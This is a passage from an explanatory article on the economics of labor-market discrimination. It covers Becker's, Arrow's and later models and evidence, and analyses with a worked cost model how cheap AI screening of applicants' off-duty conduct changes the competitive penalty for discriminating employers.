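# Does Market Competition Punish Employers Who Use Cheap AI Surveillance to Discriminate Among Job Applicants?

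## Becker's prediction that prejudice costs employers money

The economics of discrimination is the branch of labor economics that studies why equally productive workers get different wages or different chances of a job, and who bears the cost. It dates from 1957, when the American economist Gary Becker published a book arguing that an employer who turns away good workers out of dislike gives up profit to do so. Later economists went further and concluded that competition should eventually drive such employers out of business. Most research since then has dealt with race and sex, which an employer can usually see at an interview. The same reasoning may extend to traits that an employer has to look for. Employers can look for these traits cheaply with AI screening, meaning software that searches, links or scores information about applicants to help decide whom to reject.

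Suppose a warehouse owner pays a few dollars for a report on an applicant's life online and learns that the applicant campaigns for a party the owner despises, or legally uses cannabis at weekends. The owner rejects the applicant, although nothing in the report bears on how well the applicant would work. A second warehouse in the same town offers the same service at the same price but doesn't buy such reports. Will it make more money, and if so, will the first warehouse have to change how it hires or close?

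### The discrimination coefficient

In an encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker (1968) measured the strength of a prejudice by the income a person will give up to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. To readers who found this cold, Becker replied that "a hatred cannot be very strong" if the person who feels it will give up nothing to satisfy it. Becker had already applied this idea to employers in a 1957 book, arguing that whoever discriminates must "either pay or forfeit income for this privilege" (quoted in Pager (2016), *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*).

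The discrimination coefficient, written d, is the money an employer would give up to avoid one worker with the disliked trait. Here it is a sum per hour. An employer with coefficient d treats the wage w of the disliked group as if it were w + d. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, a set of MIT lecture notes, writes this as a choice between two groups of workers who are perfect substitutes for each other. Let group A earn $30 an hour and group B, the disliked group, $27. If A and B also stand for the hours that the employer buys from each group, the employer picks them to make the following as large as possible:

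U = p × F(A + B) − 30A − 27B − dB

F is the firm's output and p is the price of that output, so everything before the last term is ordinary profit. The last term is the employer's distaste, valued at d dollars for each hour that someone from group B works, and it never appears in the accounts. An extra hour from either group adds the same output, so the employer only has to compare 30 with 27 + d.

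An employer with d = $2 acts as if group B's wage were $29, which is below group A's $30, and hires group B. An employer with d = $5 acts as if it were $32, hires group A, and pays $3 an hour more than necessary. For 100 workers at 2,000 hours each, that comes to $600,000 a year. The profit a discriminating employer loses relative to a rival who does not discriminate is called the competitive penalty. If anything, the $600,000 figure is too low, because it holds the workforce at 100, and a firm paying $27 would usually hire more people than a firm paying $30.

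The $600,000 loss depends on the wage gap in the market, not on how strongly the employer dislikes group B. An employer with d = $50 also hires group A and also loses $3 an hour. In a comment printed with Alchian and Kessel (1962), *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, Becker explained that the money cost of discriminating is, at the margin, the difference between what it costs to employ the disliked group and what it costs to employ an equally productive one. His example was equal-pay legislation. If the law requires the employer to pay both groups $30, refusing group B costs nothing, and even an employer with d = 10 cents will do it.

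The employer with d = $5 accepts this loss willingly. Spending $3 an hour to avoid something they would pay $5 to avoid leaves them $2 an hour better off by their own reckoning, so seeing the accounts would not change their behavior. Alchian and Kessel therefore treated discrimination as a kind of consumption, like thick carpets in the office.

### Where the wage gap comes from

Workers in group B end up with the least prejudiced employers, who are the first to find them a bargain. If those employers have jobs for everyone in the group, the group's wage should fall little, if at all. If they do not, some workers must go to more prejudiced employers, who will hire them only at a wage low enough to offset the distaste. The marginal discriminator is the most prejudiced employer that group B workers must still work for, and that employer's distaste sets the wage for the whole group. In the example,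 this employer has a d of $3.

As Cain (1984) points out in *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination*, employers more prejudiced than that do not affect the gap, because they do not bid for group B at all. If all the $5 employers became $50 employers, the gap would stay at $3. If enough employers with no distaste entered the market, it would shrink. The average level of prejudice can thus be high while the wage gap is negligible, provided that the group is small and some employers have little distaste for it. If the group grows, the gap widens, because the extra workers have to find jobs with more prejudiced employers.

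The gap need not be in pay. An employer that profits from other employers' prejudice may instead give workers worse conditions. Foote and colleagues studied the Ford Motor Company, which was more willing than other employers to hire Black workers. Ford profited from the others' prejudice by putting Black workers in hot, dangerous foundry jobs, where quit rates were generally high.

### What Arrow inferred and what Becker claimed

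Kenneth Arrow extended Becker's argument to the long run. The firm that hires group B at $27 has lower costs than its rivals, so it can cut its price, take their customers and hire more of group B. Investors also move their money toward the higher return. If firms can expand without their unit costs rising, this continues until the least prejudiced employers have hired everyone in group B. There should be some employers with d = 0, such as owners without the prejudice, members of group B who start businesses, or investors who never meet the staff. Once such employers have jobs for everyone in the group, the wage gap closes.

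In a 1973 passage that Cain quotes, Arrow wrote that "only the least discriminatory firms survive", and that if any firms did not discriminate at all, they would be the only survivors. He meant this as a criticism. Black workers in the United States still earned less than white workers after generations of competition, so a model in which competition closes the gap "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain", as he had put it in 1972. In an earlier memorandum, *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1971), Arrow had found a similar problem with a related model, which implied the segregation that people could observe between firms but also implied equal wages, contrary to what they observed.

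This combination of segregation and equal wages weakens the argument that competition drives out prejudiced firms. A prejudiced firm is at a disadvantage only while group B is cheaper to hire. If tolerant employers bid group B's wage up to $30 before the prejudiced firm fails, it can keep hiring only from group A at the same $30 everyone else pays, and lose nothing. So competition might remove the prejudiced employers, or it might remove only the wage gap. The model also implies that the penalty is largest where the prejudice is common, since only a common prejudice makes good workers cheaper to hire. If a lone warehouse owner rejects cannabis users in a town where no other employer cares, his wage bill hardly rises, though identifying and rejecting them may have other costs.

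Becker's 1968 article states that competition often softens the effects of prejudice and sometimes eliminates them, but that discrimination "at times even flourishes" in competitive economies. Economists often credit Becker with predicting that competition ends discrimination, a prediction he did not make. Cain traces Becker's disagreement with Arrow to their assumptions about costs. Becker regarded constant unit costs as a special case; for example, a tolerant firm cannot grow indefinitely if good managers are scarce. Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), says that whether tolerant employers drive out prejudiced ones depends on how tastes vary among potential employers and on firms' production functions, meaning how output responds as a firm adds workers and equipment. It also calls employees and customers far more important sources of discrimination than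 employers. Kevin Murphy, a Chicago economist, wrote in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) that, in Becker's view, competition is a strong force against labor-market discrimination but will not abolish it.

Becker did compare industries. According to Alchian and Kessel, the data in his 1957 book showed that monopolistic enterprises discriminated against Black workers more often than competitive ones did. This puzzled them, because a monopoly's owner should want money as much as anyone else. They argued that governments limit the profits of many monopolies, openly for public utilities and through the threat of antitrust action for others. A manager who cannot take home the $600,000 therefore has little reason not to spend it on hiring people whose company he prefers.

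Alchian and Kessel tested the theory on 352 graduates of Harvard Business School, 36 percent of whom were Jewish. Among the 74 who worked in finance, transport, communications and utilities, which they classed as relatively monopolized, less than 18 percent were Jewish, compared with over 41 percent in the other industries. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one school and does not show whether employers refused Jewish graduates or whether the graduates preferred other industries or expected to be refused.

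### Competition for customers and competition for workers

Firms compete with other sellers for customers and with other employers for workers, and a firm can face one kind of competition without the other. Competition for customers determines whether a firm that wastes $600,000 a year can stay open, while competition for workers determines whether a rejected applicant can find another job at a decent wage.

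Cain warns against confusing an employer's power in the market where it sells with its power in the market where it hires. A utility may be the only seller of electricity in its region and still have to match the going wage for accountants, because every other business also wants them. It can refuse to hire any accountants from group B without lowering their pay, because other employers will hire them. A meatpacking plant in a small town may sell into a competitive national market but be the only large employer for fifty miles. It may therefore have monopsony power, the power to pay workers less than their output is worth because they have few alternatives, and that changes how much the plant and the applicant each lose from a rejection. The claim that a "concentrated market" protects discriminators is ambiguous unless it specifies which market is concentrated.

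### Distaste and guesswork

The discussion so far concerns taste-based discrimination, which means treating equally productive workers differently because the employer, co-workers or customers dislike a trait they have. The employer in the example knows that group B is just as productive, but real employers often have to guess how good an applicant is. Statistical discrimination means judging a person by their group's real or supposed average because their own productivity is hard to see. A manager who rejects a cannabis user out of disgust discriminates by taste, while one who rejects the user solely on the belief that users miss more shifts discriminates statistically.

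Becker's penalty applies without complication only to a manager who rejects users out of disgust. Another manager may feel no disgust but believe that users miss more shifts. If that belief is true and the firm has no cheap way to tell which users will miss shifts, rejecting them all saves money, and competition rewards the policy. If the belief is false, the manager loses money by passing over good workers, just as a bigot would, though evidence might change this manager's mind.

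Taste-based and statistical discrimination are hard to tell apart in practice. Lippens, Baert and colleagues (2020), in *Is Labour Market Discrimination against Ethnic Minorities Better Explained by Taste or Statistics?*, reviewed 48 studies. They found support for the taste explanation in 20 of the 30 studies that examined it, and for the statistical one in 18 of 34. Evidence from experiments, most of which looked at hiring, tended to favor the taste explanation. The tally weights weak and strong studies equally, and the studies measured the two motives in very different ways, but it gives no reason to dismiss either motive.

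### Private conduct as the disliked trait

Off-duty conduct is what a person lawfully says or does outside work, such as posts, politics, union activity, religion, drinking or cannabis use. Rejecting someone for it is discrimination in the economic sense whenever it does not affect output, which Cain defines to include regular attendance, dependability and cooperation. By this definition, an employer discriminates by rejecting a weekend drinker who arrives on Monday rested and on time, but not by rejecting one who misses Mondays, because that person would do less work.

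Other people's reactions can make it harder to separate discrimination from differences in productivity. If colleagues dislike an applicant's politics so much that they obstruct the applicant's work, Cain still calls the result discrimination, because their prejudice caused the drop in output. Cain is less sure about customers, because where pleasing the customer is the product, a worker whose posts repel customers does, in a sense, produce less.

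Anti-discrimination statutes generally list particular traits, such as race, sex and religion, and in many places an employer may lawfully reject someone over a political post or use of a legal drug. Becker's theory does not depend on such a list. *The Economics of Discrimination* includes social class and personality alongside race and religion, and even uses physical beauty as an example of a trait that people pay for with little objection from others. Under the theory, a legal rejection can therefore still cost the employer money.

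In 1962, Alchian and Kessel considered a case similar to the modern one. They reasoned that Communists, whom most American employers then detested, should be overrepresented in highly competitive businesses, where turning down a good worker cost the owner money. They expected the same of ex-convicts and defrocked priests, but offered no figures for any of these groups.

Their reasoning assumes that employers know who the Communists are. Becker's main cases were groups whose members an employer could usually recognize on sight, and Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, still defines discrimination as different treatment based on "observable identities". An employer cannot see a political belief, however, without searching for it. A Communist who kept quiet in 1962 earned the same wage as anyone else, so the only Communists a tolerant rival could have hired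 for less were those whom other employers had already found out.

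## Why discriminating employers might survive in theory

Arrow's inference holds only if tolerant firms earn more than prejudiced ones, someone acts on that difference by opening a rival warehouse, expanding one or buying the prejudiced owner out, and the prejudiced owner then gives way. Economists have proposed several reasons why this may not happen. In some, the owner gives up profit to discriminate but stays open, while in others the prejudice costs nothing or even earns money.

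### Owners who accept less profit

Alchian and Kessel concluded that market pressure would not eliminate voluntary sacrifices like the $600,000 a year that the owner with d = $5 gives up. But that depends on how much other people offer the owner for the business.

Suppose the warehouse earns $1 million a year with the group A workforce its owner insists on, but would earn $1.6 million with workers from group B. A buyer without the prejudice could then offer the owner the equivalent of, say, $1.3 million a year. An owner who only wants to avoid group B should accept, because selling would make them $300,000 a year richer and they would still not have to deal with anyone from group B.

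Salamanca and Feld (2016), in *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market*, give the general rule that a firm survives in the long run if no buyer could earn more from it than the present owner gets, counting satisfaction as well as money. Owners who dislike group B fail this test whenever an unprejudiced buyer is available. They lose satisfaction if they employ group B and money if they avoid it, so they never get more out of the firm than the buyer would.

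Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, changed one assumption, so that owners enjoy employing group A rather than dislike employing group B. If that enjoyment is worth $5 for each hour worked, the owner gets $1 million in profit and another $1 million in satisfaction, so the buyer's $1.6 million isn't enough. The same holds for any owner of this type who hires group A, because they do so only if the enjoyment is worth more than the extra $3 an hour. Their satisfaction therefore always exceeds the $600,000 that a buyer would save.

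The two owners hire the same people at the same wages, but for different reasons. An owner who wants to work among fellow members of a church would lose that by selling the business, while an owner who dislikes being around cannabis users could sell it to get away from them. Goldberg's version is more convincing when the favored group is small. It is hard to believe that an owner takes a separate pleasure in each of the many employees who don't use cannabis, and this looks more like dislike of those who do. Still, favoring one group doesn't always mean disliking another. Salamanca and Feld cite the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, in which the correlation between feeling close to white people and feeling close to Black people is about 0.24. If liking one group meant disliking the other, the correlation would be near −1.

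Some owners will never sell, so the pressure on them has to come from new firms. Tolerant competitors enter, and prices fall until those competitors earn only an ordinary return. The prejudiced owner earns $600,000 less than that and has to accept a poor return on their capital or low pay for their own work. Owners who act out of favoritism face the same pressure. In Salamanca and Feld's model, an owner whose favoritism is strong enough loses money and closes.

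Charles and Guryan (2006), in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination*, doubted that even an owner who acts from dislike would close the business so readily. An owner who closes usually has to take a job, possibly alongside people from group B. The standard argument assumes that the dislike disappears when the owner becomes an employee. If it doesn't, the owner will close only when the money lost by staying open outweighs the discomfort of working with them. For a shop with five workers, a loss of $3 an hour per worker comes to $30,000 a year, and some owners might pay that to keep choosing whom they work with.

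This argument holds only if workplaces are mixed, since otherwise the former owner could take a job working only with group A. It also applies better to a shopkeeper than to an investor, who can sell shares without having met the staff. Charles and Guryan did find that white employers in the General Social Survey were more prejudiced than the average white worker, even though competition should have left the less prejudiced employers in business. But people who want to choose their colleagues may also be more likely to start a business.

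### Monopoly profits that pay for prejudice

A warehouse that is the only one in its region may earn $3 million a year more than it needs to stay in business, a surplus economists call a rent. Its owner can give up $600,000 of that every year to discriminate without risking closure, while a warehouse with many rivals may not have $600,000 to spare. Rents are the main theoretical reason to expect more discrimination where few firms sell a product, provided that something keeps new sellers out.

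Rents let an employer afford to discriminate without reducing what discrimination costs, which is why discrimination by monopolies puzzled Alchian and Kessel. Where investors can freely buy and sell firms, the people who can make the most money from a monopoly should end up controlling it, so a lack of rival sellers doesn't by itself protect a prejudiced manager. Alchian and Kessel made an exception for rents that belong to a person, such as the earning power of the singer Bing Crosby, because nobody else can take those over.

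Alchian and Kessel argued that monopolies discriminate because governments limit the profit their owners can keep. That limit matters only to a firm that has reached it. A utility earning less than its regulator allows keeps every dollar it saves, so it has the ordinary reason not to waste money on prejudice. Alchian and Kessel expected utilities to control costs more tightly during inflation, when costs rise faster than regulators approve higher prices. If they were right, a comparison of concentrated and competitive industries may show little unless it separates firms that can keep extra profit from firms that can't.

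Rents can also lower the cost of rejecting people. Suppose a profitable firm pays $36 an hour for work that pays $30 elsewhere. It will have a queue of good applicants, and Alchian and Kessel expected such employers to choose among them by congeniality or looks. The firm then loses almost nothing by rejecting a qualified applicant over a political post, because the next person in the queue is as good and gets the same wage. More competition for customers would shrink the surplus that funds the high wage, and therefore the queue.

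### Search costs and the offers of tolerant employers

In Becker's model, a worker rejected by one employer can go straight to another. In 1995 the economist Dan Black worked out what happens when looking for a job takes time and money. Lang and Lehmann (2012) present a simple version of his model in their survey of theories of racial discrimination. A fraction θ of firms will not hire workers from group B at any wage, and the rest have no prejudice. Every worker produces P dollars of output an hour, and visiting one more firm costs the worker κ.

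Workers from group A get an offer at every firm they visit, so each additional offer costs them κ, while workers from group B get offers at only a fraction 1 − θ of firms and so face an average cost of κ/(1 − θ). If a quarter of firms refuse to hire group B, its workers' cost per offer is a third higher. Workers learn how much they would like a job when they arrive at the firm, and they accept an offer if the wage plus the value they place on the job itself is at least V, the value of continuing to search. V is lower for group B because each offer costs them more to find, so they accept jobs that workers from group A would turn down.

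An unprejudiced firm takes advantage of this. It chooses the wage w that makes the following as large as possible:

[1 − F(V − w)] × (P − w)

The first part is the chance that the worker accepts, where F gives the share of workers whose liking for the job falls below a given level. The second part is the firm's profit if the worker accepts. A lower wage raises that profit but reduces the chance of acceptance. Because group B workers are more willing to accept, the firm can pay them less before it loses too many of them, and it does so even though it does not dislike them.

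Lang and Lehmann give a numerical example of this. Rescaled to the wages in the warehouse example, each worker produces $42 an hour, one firm in ten refuses group B, and the other nine have no prejudice. Group A then earns $30 an hour and group B $27. The gap depends heavily on how much workers' liking for jobs varies. If that liking varies evenly between two limits, group B's wage is P − (P − w)/√(1 − θ), where P is a worker's hourly output, θ is the share of firms that refuse group B, and w is now group A's wage. The same inputs then give group B about $29.35.

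Becker's marginal discriminator matters less when search is costly. Altonji and Blank (2021), in *Race and Gender in the Labor Market*, explain that the whole distribution of prejudice then matters, and that a small group can be at a disadvantage. Lang, Manove and Dickens (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, found that even mild distaste can produce large wage gaps. In their model, firms announce wages and workers choose where to apply. An employer with two equally qualified applicants can act on a slight preference at no cost. Applicants who expect to lose every tie are therefore better off applying for lower-paid jobs that attract fewer competitors.

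Costly search explains why rejection hurts applicants, but not how prejudiced firms stay in business. In the example, a tolerant firm makes $15 an hour on a worker from group B and $12 on one from group A, so a firm that refuses group B gives up the more profitable workers. Lang and Lehmann conclude that enough unprejudiced entrants would still drive the prejudiced firms out. Black avoided this result by assuming that entrepreneurial skill is scarce, so that able but prejudiced owners can pay for their prejudice out of the rents on their skill. Lang and Lehmann also suggest that tolerant firms may not find it worth entering if hiring from group B makes it harder to recruit from group A.

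The model also fits the facts only if prejudice is common among employers. American data on high school graduates put the median spell of unemployment at about 22 weeks for white workers and 29 for Black workers. Lang and Lehmann calculate that refusals to hire Black workers could explain that difference only if the firms refusing offered at least a quarter of all jobs, and probably many more. They consider this unrealistic, given how far expressed prejudice has fallen in surveys. Borowczyk-Martins, however, estimated a search model and concluded that employer prejudice in the United States is strong and widespread. Murali and Yang (2025), in *Macroeconomics of Racial Disparities*, attribute 57 percent of the racial gap in unemployment and 48 percent of the gap in average wages to discriminatory hiring. These percentages depend on the models being right, since the researchers infer prejudice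 from employment and wages rather than observing it directly.

### Testing the marginal discriminator

If workers can search for jobs with little effort or expense, prejudiced employers can survive in the easier way that Arrow's model implied. Once tolerant firms have jobs for everyone in group B, prejudiced employers can refuse to hire from the group without raising their wage bill. This result depends on Becker's claim that the marginal employer's prejudice, rather than the average employer's, sets the wage gap.

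Nobody tested this claim directly for fifty years, until Charles and Guryan did in a 2007 version of their paper. They used white adults' answers to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004, on matters such as interracial marriage and voting for a Black president. They left out questions about government policy, because the answers might reflect views on government instead of race, and combined the rest into an index of prejudice. They then used wage records for full-time male workers from 1977 to 2002 to calculate the wage gap between Black and white men in each of 45 states, after allowing for education and experience. The gap averaged about 12 percent.

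They could not observe the marginal discriminator, so they estimated that employer's position from the Black share of each state's workforce. If Black workers make up 10 percent of the workforce and the least prejudiced employers hire them first, the marginal employer should be about a tenth of the way up a ranking of employers from least to most prejudiced, or a quarter of the way up if the share is 25 percent.

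A state's wage gap had a statistically reliable relationship with prejudice at the estimated margin, but not with average prejudice. Where marginal prejudice was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between states), the gap was nearly 3 percentage points wider, almost a quarter of the average gap. When Charles and Guryan included both measures, only marginal prejudice was associated with lower Black wages.

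They also compared white respondents at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of prejudice. Prejudice at the 50th and 90th percentiles had almost no relationship with wages. Prejudice at the 10th percentile was clearly related to wages only after they adjusted for the Black share of the workforce. Without that adjustment, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Where the Black share was 10 percentage points higher, the wage gap was about 3 points wider. Becker's model predicts this, but Black's model predicts that minority workers earn more as their share of the labor market grows.

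In the published version of *Prejudice and Wages* (2008), Charles and Guryan estimated that prejudice accounts for one-quarter of the racial wage gap. According to Chicago Booth's *Minding the Racial Wage Gap*, their estimates imply that an 18-year-old Black man would lose about $34,000 over his lifetime by working in Florida instead of Massachusetts, and about $115,000 by working in Mississippi instead of Wisconsin.

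The results held up when Charles and Guryan allowed for differences in test scores, looked only at Southern states, or used each state's Black population share in 1920 instead of the recent one. But they had no source of variation in prejudice that was independent of a state's other characteristics, and they warned against reading the estimates as firmly causal. Their measure of the margin also assumes firms of equal size and complete segregation, neither of which is realistic. Lang and Lehmann add that the theory explains changes over time less well than differences across states, because measured prejudice fell fairly steadily while the wage gap did not. The test supports Becker's account of who sets the wage, but it doesn't show that competition removes employers who refuse to hire Black workers.

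Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, pointed out that hiring experiments that send matched applicants to a sample of firms measure discrimination by the average firm, while the marginal firm determines discrimination in the market. If half of employers reject cannabis users in an experiment, users may still earn as much as anyone else, provided that the other half have jobs for them. Rejecting drinkers would be more expensive where most adults drink, because employers who insist on abstainers would have to compete for a small pool of workers and bid up their pay.

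### Customers and co-workers

Now suppose a restaurant owner has no prejudice but the customers do. A waiter serves ten customers an hour, and each will pay 50 cents less if the waiter comes from group B. Employing a waiter from group B loses $5 an hour in sales and saves $3 in wages. An owner who refuses to hire from group B therefore makes $2 an hour more than one who doesn't, so competition favors the owner who discriminates. *Entrepreneurship and the Taste for Discrimination*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics*, argues that entrepreneurs compete away the inefficiencies of discrimination, but treats discrimination by consumers as a more difficult case.

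The usual reply is that workers can take jobs where customers don't see them, such as washing dishes in a restaurant. Altonji and Blank note that customers' prejudice affects wages less if group B can serve customers who aren't prejudiced or work in jobs without customer contact. If customers' prejudice drives rejections, the contact gap (the difference between two groups of matched applicants in the share whom employers contact) should be wider in jobs that deal with the public.

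When workers in one group dislike working beside another, competition favors segregated workplaces. If workers from group A want an extra $2 an hour to work beside group B, a warehouse with 50 workers from each group pays $200,000 a year more than one of the same size that hires from a single group. All-A and all-B warehouses can pay the same wage. But group B is at a disadvantage when a firm needs people it can find only in group A, such as experienced mechanics. Hiring from group B then means paying the mechanics extra, so employers will deduct that extra pay from group B's wages or avoid hiring them.

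An applicant's posts can raise both problems. Suppose an employer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a new employee's old posts will set off a boycott costing $500,000. The expected loss is $500 a year, or 25 cents an hour. If an equally good applicant without such posts will take the same wage, an employer who cares only about profit will reject the applicant with the posts, even if the employer agrees with them. If the applicant with the posts would work for $1 an hour less, the same employer should hire that applicant.

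Moving the worker out of sight helps less here, because customers can see a post without ever meeting its author. Competition also makes the threat of losing customers more serious, since shoppers with ten similar stores nearby can easily abandon one, while customers of the only electricity supplier cannot switch. An employer in a competitive market may therefore have more reason than a monopolist to search applicants' posts.

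This reasoning works best for conduct that most customers condemn. When customers are divided over politics, rejecting one side's supporters may anger as many people as it pleases, and news of the screening could itself cause a scandal. Few shoppers are likely to boycott a warehouse over an employee's weekend cannabis use. Employers who overestimate the danger also lose good workers without any benefit, but may never discover the mistake because they can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have caused a scandal.

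Other people may also punish an employer for being tolerant. Onuchic describes a model by Pęski and Szentes in which people avoid partners from another group because they expect their own group to shun them afterward. This can happen even if nobody dislikes anyone. An employer might likewise reject a notorious applicant for fear of losing suppliers or recruits. Lang and Lehmann observe that such sanctions can sustain discrimination where hiring freely would otherwise be profitable, and that in the United States the enforcement was often violent. The fear lasts only as long as people expect others to punish tolerance, so a few employers who hire such applicants and go unpunished could undermine it.

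The effect of stronger competition therefore depends on whose taste is involved and what pays for it.

| Reason discrimination may survive | Effect of stronger competition |
|---|---|
| The owner dislikes a group and accepts less profit | Weakens it, if tolerant firms can enter or buy the business; less so if the owner would face the same dislike as an employee |
| The owner enjoys employing a favored group | Leaves it alone until the owner can no longer cover the losses |
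| Monopoly profits pay for the prejudice | Weakens it by removing the surplus |
| Search is costly for rejected workers | Weakens it if workers can reach other employers more easily; more sellers alone may change little |
| Workers sort toward tolerant employers | Narrows the wage gap but may leave the refusals alone |
| Co-workers object | Strengthens segregation between firms, though wages may stay equal |
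| Customers object, or might boycott | Strengthens it where customers know about the worker and can easily go elsewhere |

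## How cheap detection changes the penalty in theory

AI screening makes it cheaper for a warehouse owner to find out which applicants use cannabis. But the owner also loses something by turning good workers away, and cheaper screening does not necessarily change that loss.

### Detection cost and exclusion cost

A hidden trait is a characteristic, belief or habit that an employer cannot see without searching for it. Detection cost is what the employer spends to find out which applicants have the trait. Exclusion cost is what the employer then loses by rejecting productive applicants who have the trait.

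A simple model, created for this reference with dollar figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, separates the two. A share s of qualified applicants has the hidden trait, which does not affect their work. Checking one applicant costs c, and finding one more qualified applicant costs r. The discrimination coefficient d is now a sum per hire instead of per hour. For a job that lasts one year, or 2,000 hours, $2,000 per hire equals $1 an hour. At first, the model assumes that everyone earns the same wage and the check makes no mistakes.

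An employer who screens keeps checking applicants until one turns out not to have the trait. This takes 1/(1 − s) checks on average and leads to s/(1 − s) rejections, so the cost of screening per hire is:

c/(1 − s) + rs/(1 − s)

The first term is the detection cost and the second is the exclusion cost. An employer who does not screen will hire someone with the trait a fraction s of the time, so screening spares the employer sd. It is worth doing when d is greater than:

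(c + rs) / (s(1 − s))

Suppose that one applicant in ten has the trait, that replacing a rejected applicant costs $500, and that the owner has a d of $2,000. Screening then spares the owner an average of $200 per hire. If a check costs $200, screening costs $278 per hire, so the owner hires without checking. If a check costs $4, screening costs $60 per hire, so the owner screens. About $56 of that $60 is exclusion cost.

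A warehouse that hires 100 people a year would lose $6,000 by screening them, or 0.1 percent of a $6 million wage bill. The owner who avoided a visible group lost $600,000 a year with the same number of workers. The $6,000 loss is unlikely to let a rival that buys no reports drive the warehouse out of business.

The calculation assumes that the owner minds employing cannabis users even without knowing who they are. Some owners may mind only if they find out. If they would eventually find out about one user in four without screening, then screening spares them $50 per hire instead of $200, so even the $4 check isn't worth buying.

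### More employers screen, and each pays less

When the price of a check falls from $200 to $4, the value of d above which an employer screens falls from $2,778 to $600. An owner with a d of $3,000 screens at either price, but now pays $60 per hire instead of $278. The owner with a d of $2,000 didn't screen at the old price, because acting on the prejudice was too expensive, and so paid no penalty. At the new price, this owner screens and pays a small one.

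Employers who start screening only once checks are cheap have milder prejudices, which matters because mild prejudice may be much more common than strong prejudice. Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, the working-paper version of their survey, concluded from data on American attitudes that a believable model of racial discrimination could assume strong prejudice in a few people or weak prejudice in many, but not strong prejudice in many. Suppose employers' distaste for a hidden trait is spread evenly from zero to $1,000 per hire (at most 50 cents an hour). Then no employer screens when a check costs $200, but 40 percent do when it costs $4.

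Cheap checks matter most when the trait is rare, because an employer must then pay for many checks to find one person to avoid. The table shows how strong an employer's distaste must be for screening to be worthwhile, with r still at $500.

| Share of applicants with the trait | Check costs $200 | Check costs $4 | Check is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $20,707 | $909 | $505 |
| 10 percent | $2,778 | $600 | $556 |
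| 50 percent | $1,800 | $1,016 | $1,000 |

Few employers would give up $20,707 to avoid one member of a small religious sect, but many more might give up $909. The price of the check matters less for a trait that half of applicants share, such as drinking alcohol. An employer who insists on abstainers has to replace one qualified applicant for every one they hire, which costs $500 per hire however cheap the reports are.

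Even if checks were free, an employer would still have to pay to replace the people it rejects, so the threshold can't fall below r/(1 − s). AI could also lower r by helping people apply for more jobs. If r fell to $100, the threshold with a $4 check and a trait that 10 percent of applicants have would be $156, and screening would cost about $16 per hire.

But more applications do not necessarily make qualified applicants easier to find. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyzes a model in which applicants can improve their cover letters and take-home assignments, and how easily they can do so depends on a skill unrelated to the job. The more applicants differ in that skill, the closer the best hiring rule comes to ignoring these materials and using only credentials and work history. Qian and Yu also cite studies in which employers had come to value customized applications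 less, although another study found that software that made résumés clearer increased hiring. If employers have to interview more people to find a good one, r rises. If r were $800, the threshold would be $933.

Cheap checks can also reduce the exclusion cost by letting employers reject people earlier. Suppose the $500 pays for attracting five applicants at $20 each and interviewing them at $80 each, to find one who is qualified. An employer paying $200 a check would wait until after the interviews and check only the qualified applicant. At $4 a check, it can check applicants before interviewing them, so each rejection wastes $20 instead of $500. The exclusion cost falls from $56 to $11 per hire. The employer buys more checks, but the combined cost of checks and exclusion still falls from $60 to $33 per hire.

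Cheap detection removes nearly the whole penalty at a high-wage firm with a queue of equally good applicants. There, r is close to zero, so the price of the check was the only thing that made screening expensive, and the threshold falls from $2,222 to $44.

### When rejected workers are no bargain

In Becker's model, a tolerant firm profits by hiring group B for less. That is harder when the trait is hidden and few people have it. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs and 1,000 workers, 100 of whom have the trait. Employers with 600 of the jobs screen out workers who have it, so the other 400 jobs go to the 100 excluded workers and 300 others. The tolerant employers don't know who has the trait, and they have to pay the going wage of $30 an hour to attract the 300, so they pay everyone $30. Their only advantage is the $60 per hire they save by not screening.

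This also limits what the excluded workers lose. They earn the same wage, though they may need to apply to two or three employers for each offer instead of one. Lang and Lehmann call a labor market discriminatory only if the disliked group ends up worse off. By that definition, a town could have many discriminating employers without having a discriminatory labor market, provided workers could find other jobs quickly and easily. A machinist from the disliked group would still be worse off there if every employer who needs machinists screened.

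Now suppose that employers with 950 of the jobs screen. They all want workers without the trait, but there are only 900. The tolerant employers have 50 jobs for the 100 excluded workers, so the other 50 must find work with employers who would prefer to reject them. If the least prejudiced of those employers has a d of $2,000, the excluded workers' wage has to fall by about $1 an hour before any of those employers will hire them. A tolerant firm can then advertise jobs at $29 an hour without screening, and workers rejected elsewhere will apply. With 50 such workers it saves about $100,000 a year, so employers who refuse to hire them now pay a substantial penalty.

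The penalty may not last. Tolerant employers need to take over only 50 of the 950 screening jobs to close the wage gap again, which a single new warehouse could do. The remaining 900 screening jobs then go to the 900 workers without the trait, at the same $30 everyone else earns. As in Arrow's model, competition restores the excluded workers' wages without removing the employers who exclude them, and very little competition is needed when the group is small.

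Cheap detection could also give unprejudiced employers a reason to screen applicants. In Black's search model, unprejudiced firms pay group B less because they know its members get fewer offers. A firm can do this with a hidden trait only if it finds out who has it, which it can do with a $4 report. If most other employers screen, the firm can use the report to identify applicants who are likely to accept a low offer.

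### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose the check flags 80 percent of applicants who have the trait (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of those who don't (its false-positive rate). Of 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 have the trait, and the check flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the other 900. An employer who trusts the results rejects 125 people, or 12.5 percent of applicants, and 36 percent of those rejected do not have the trait.

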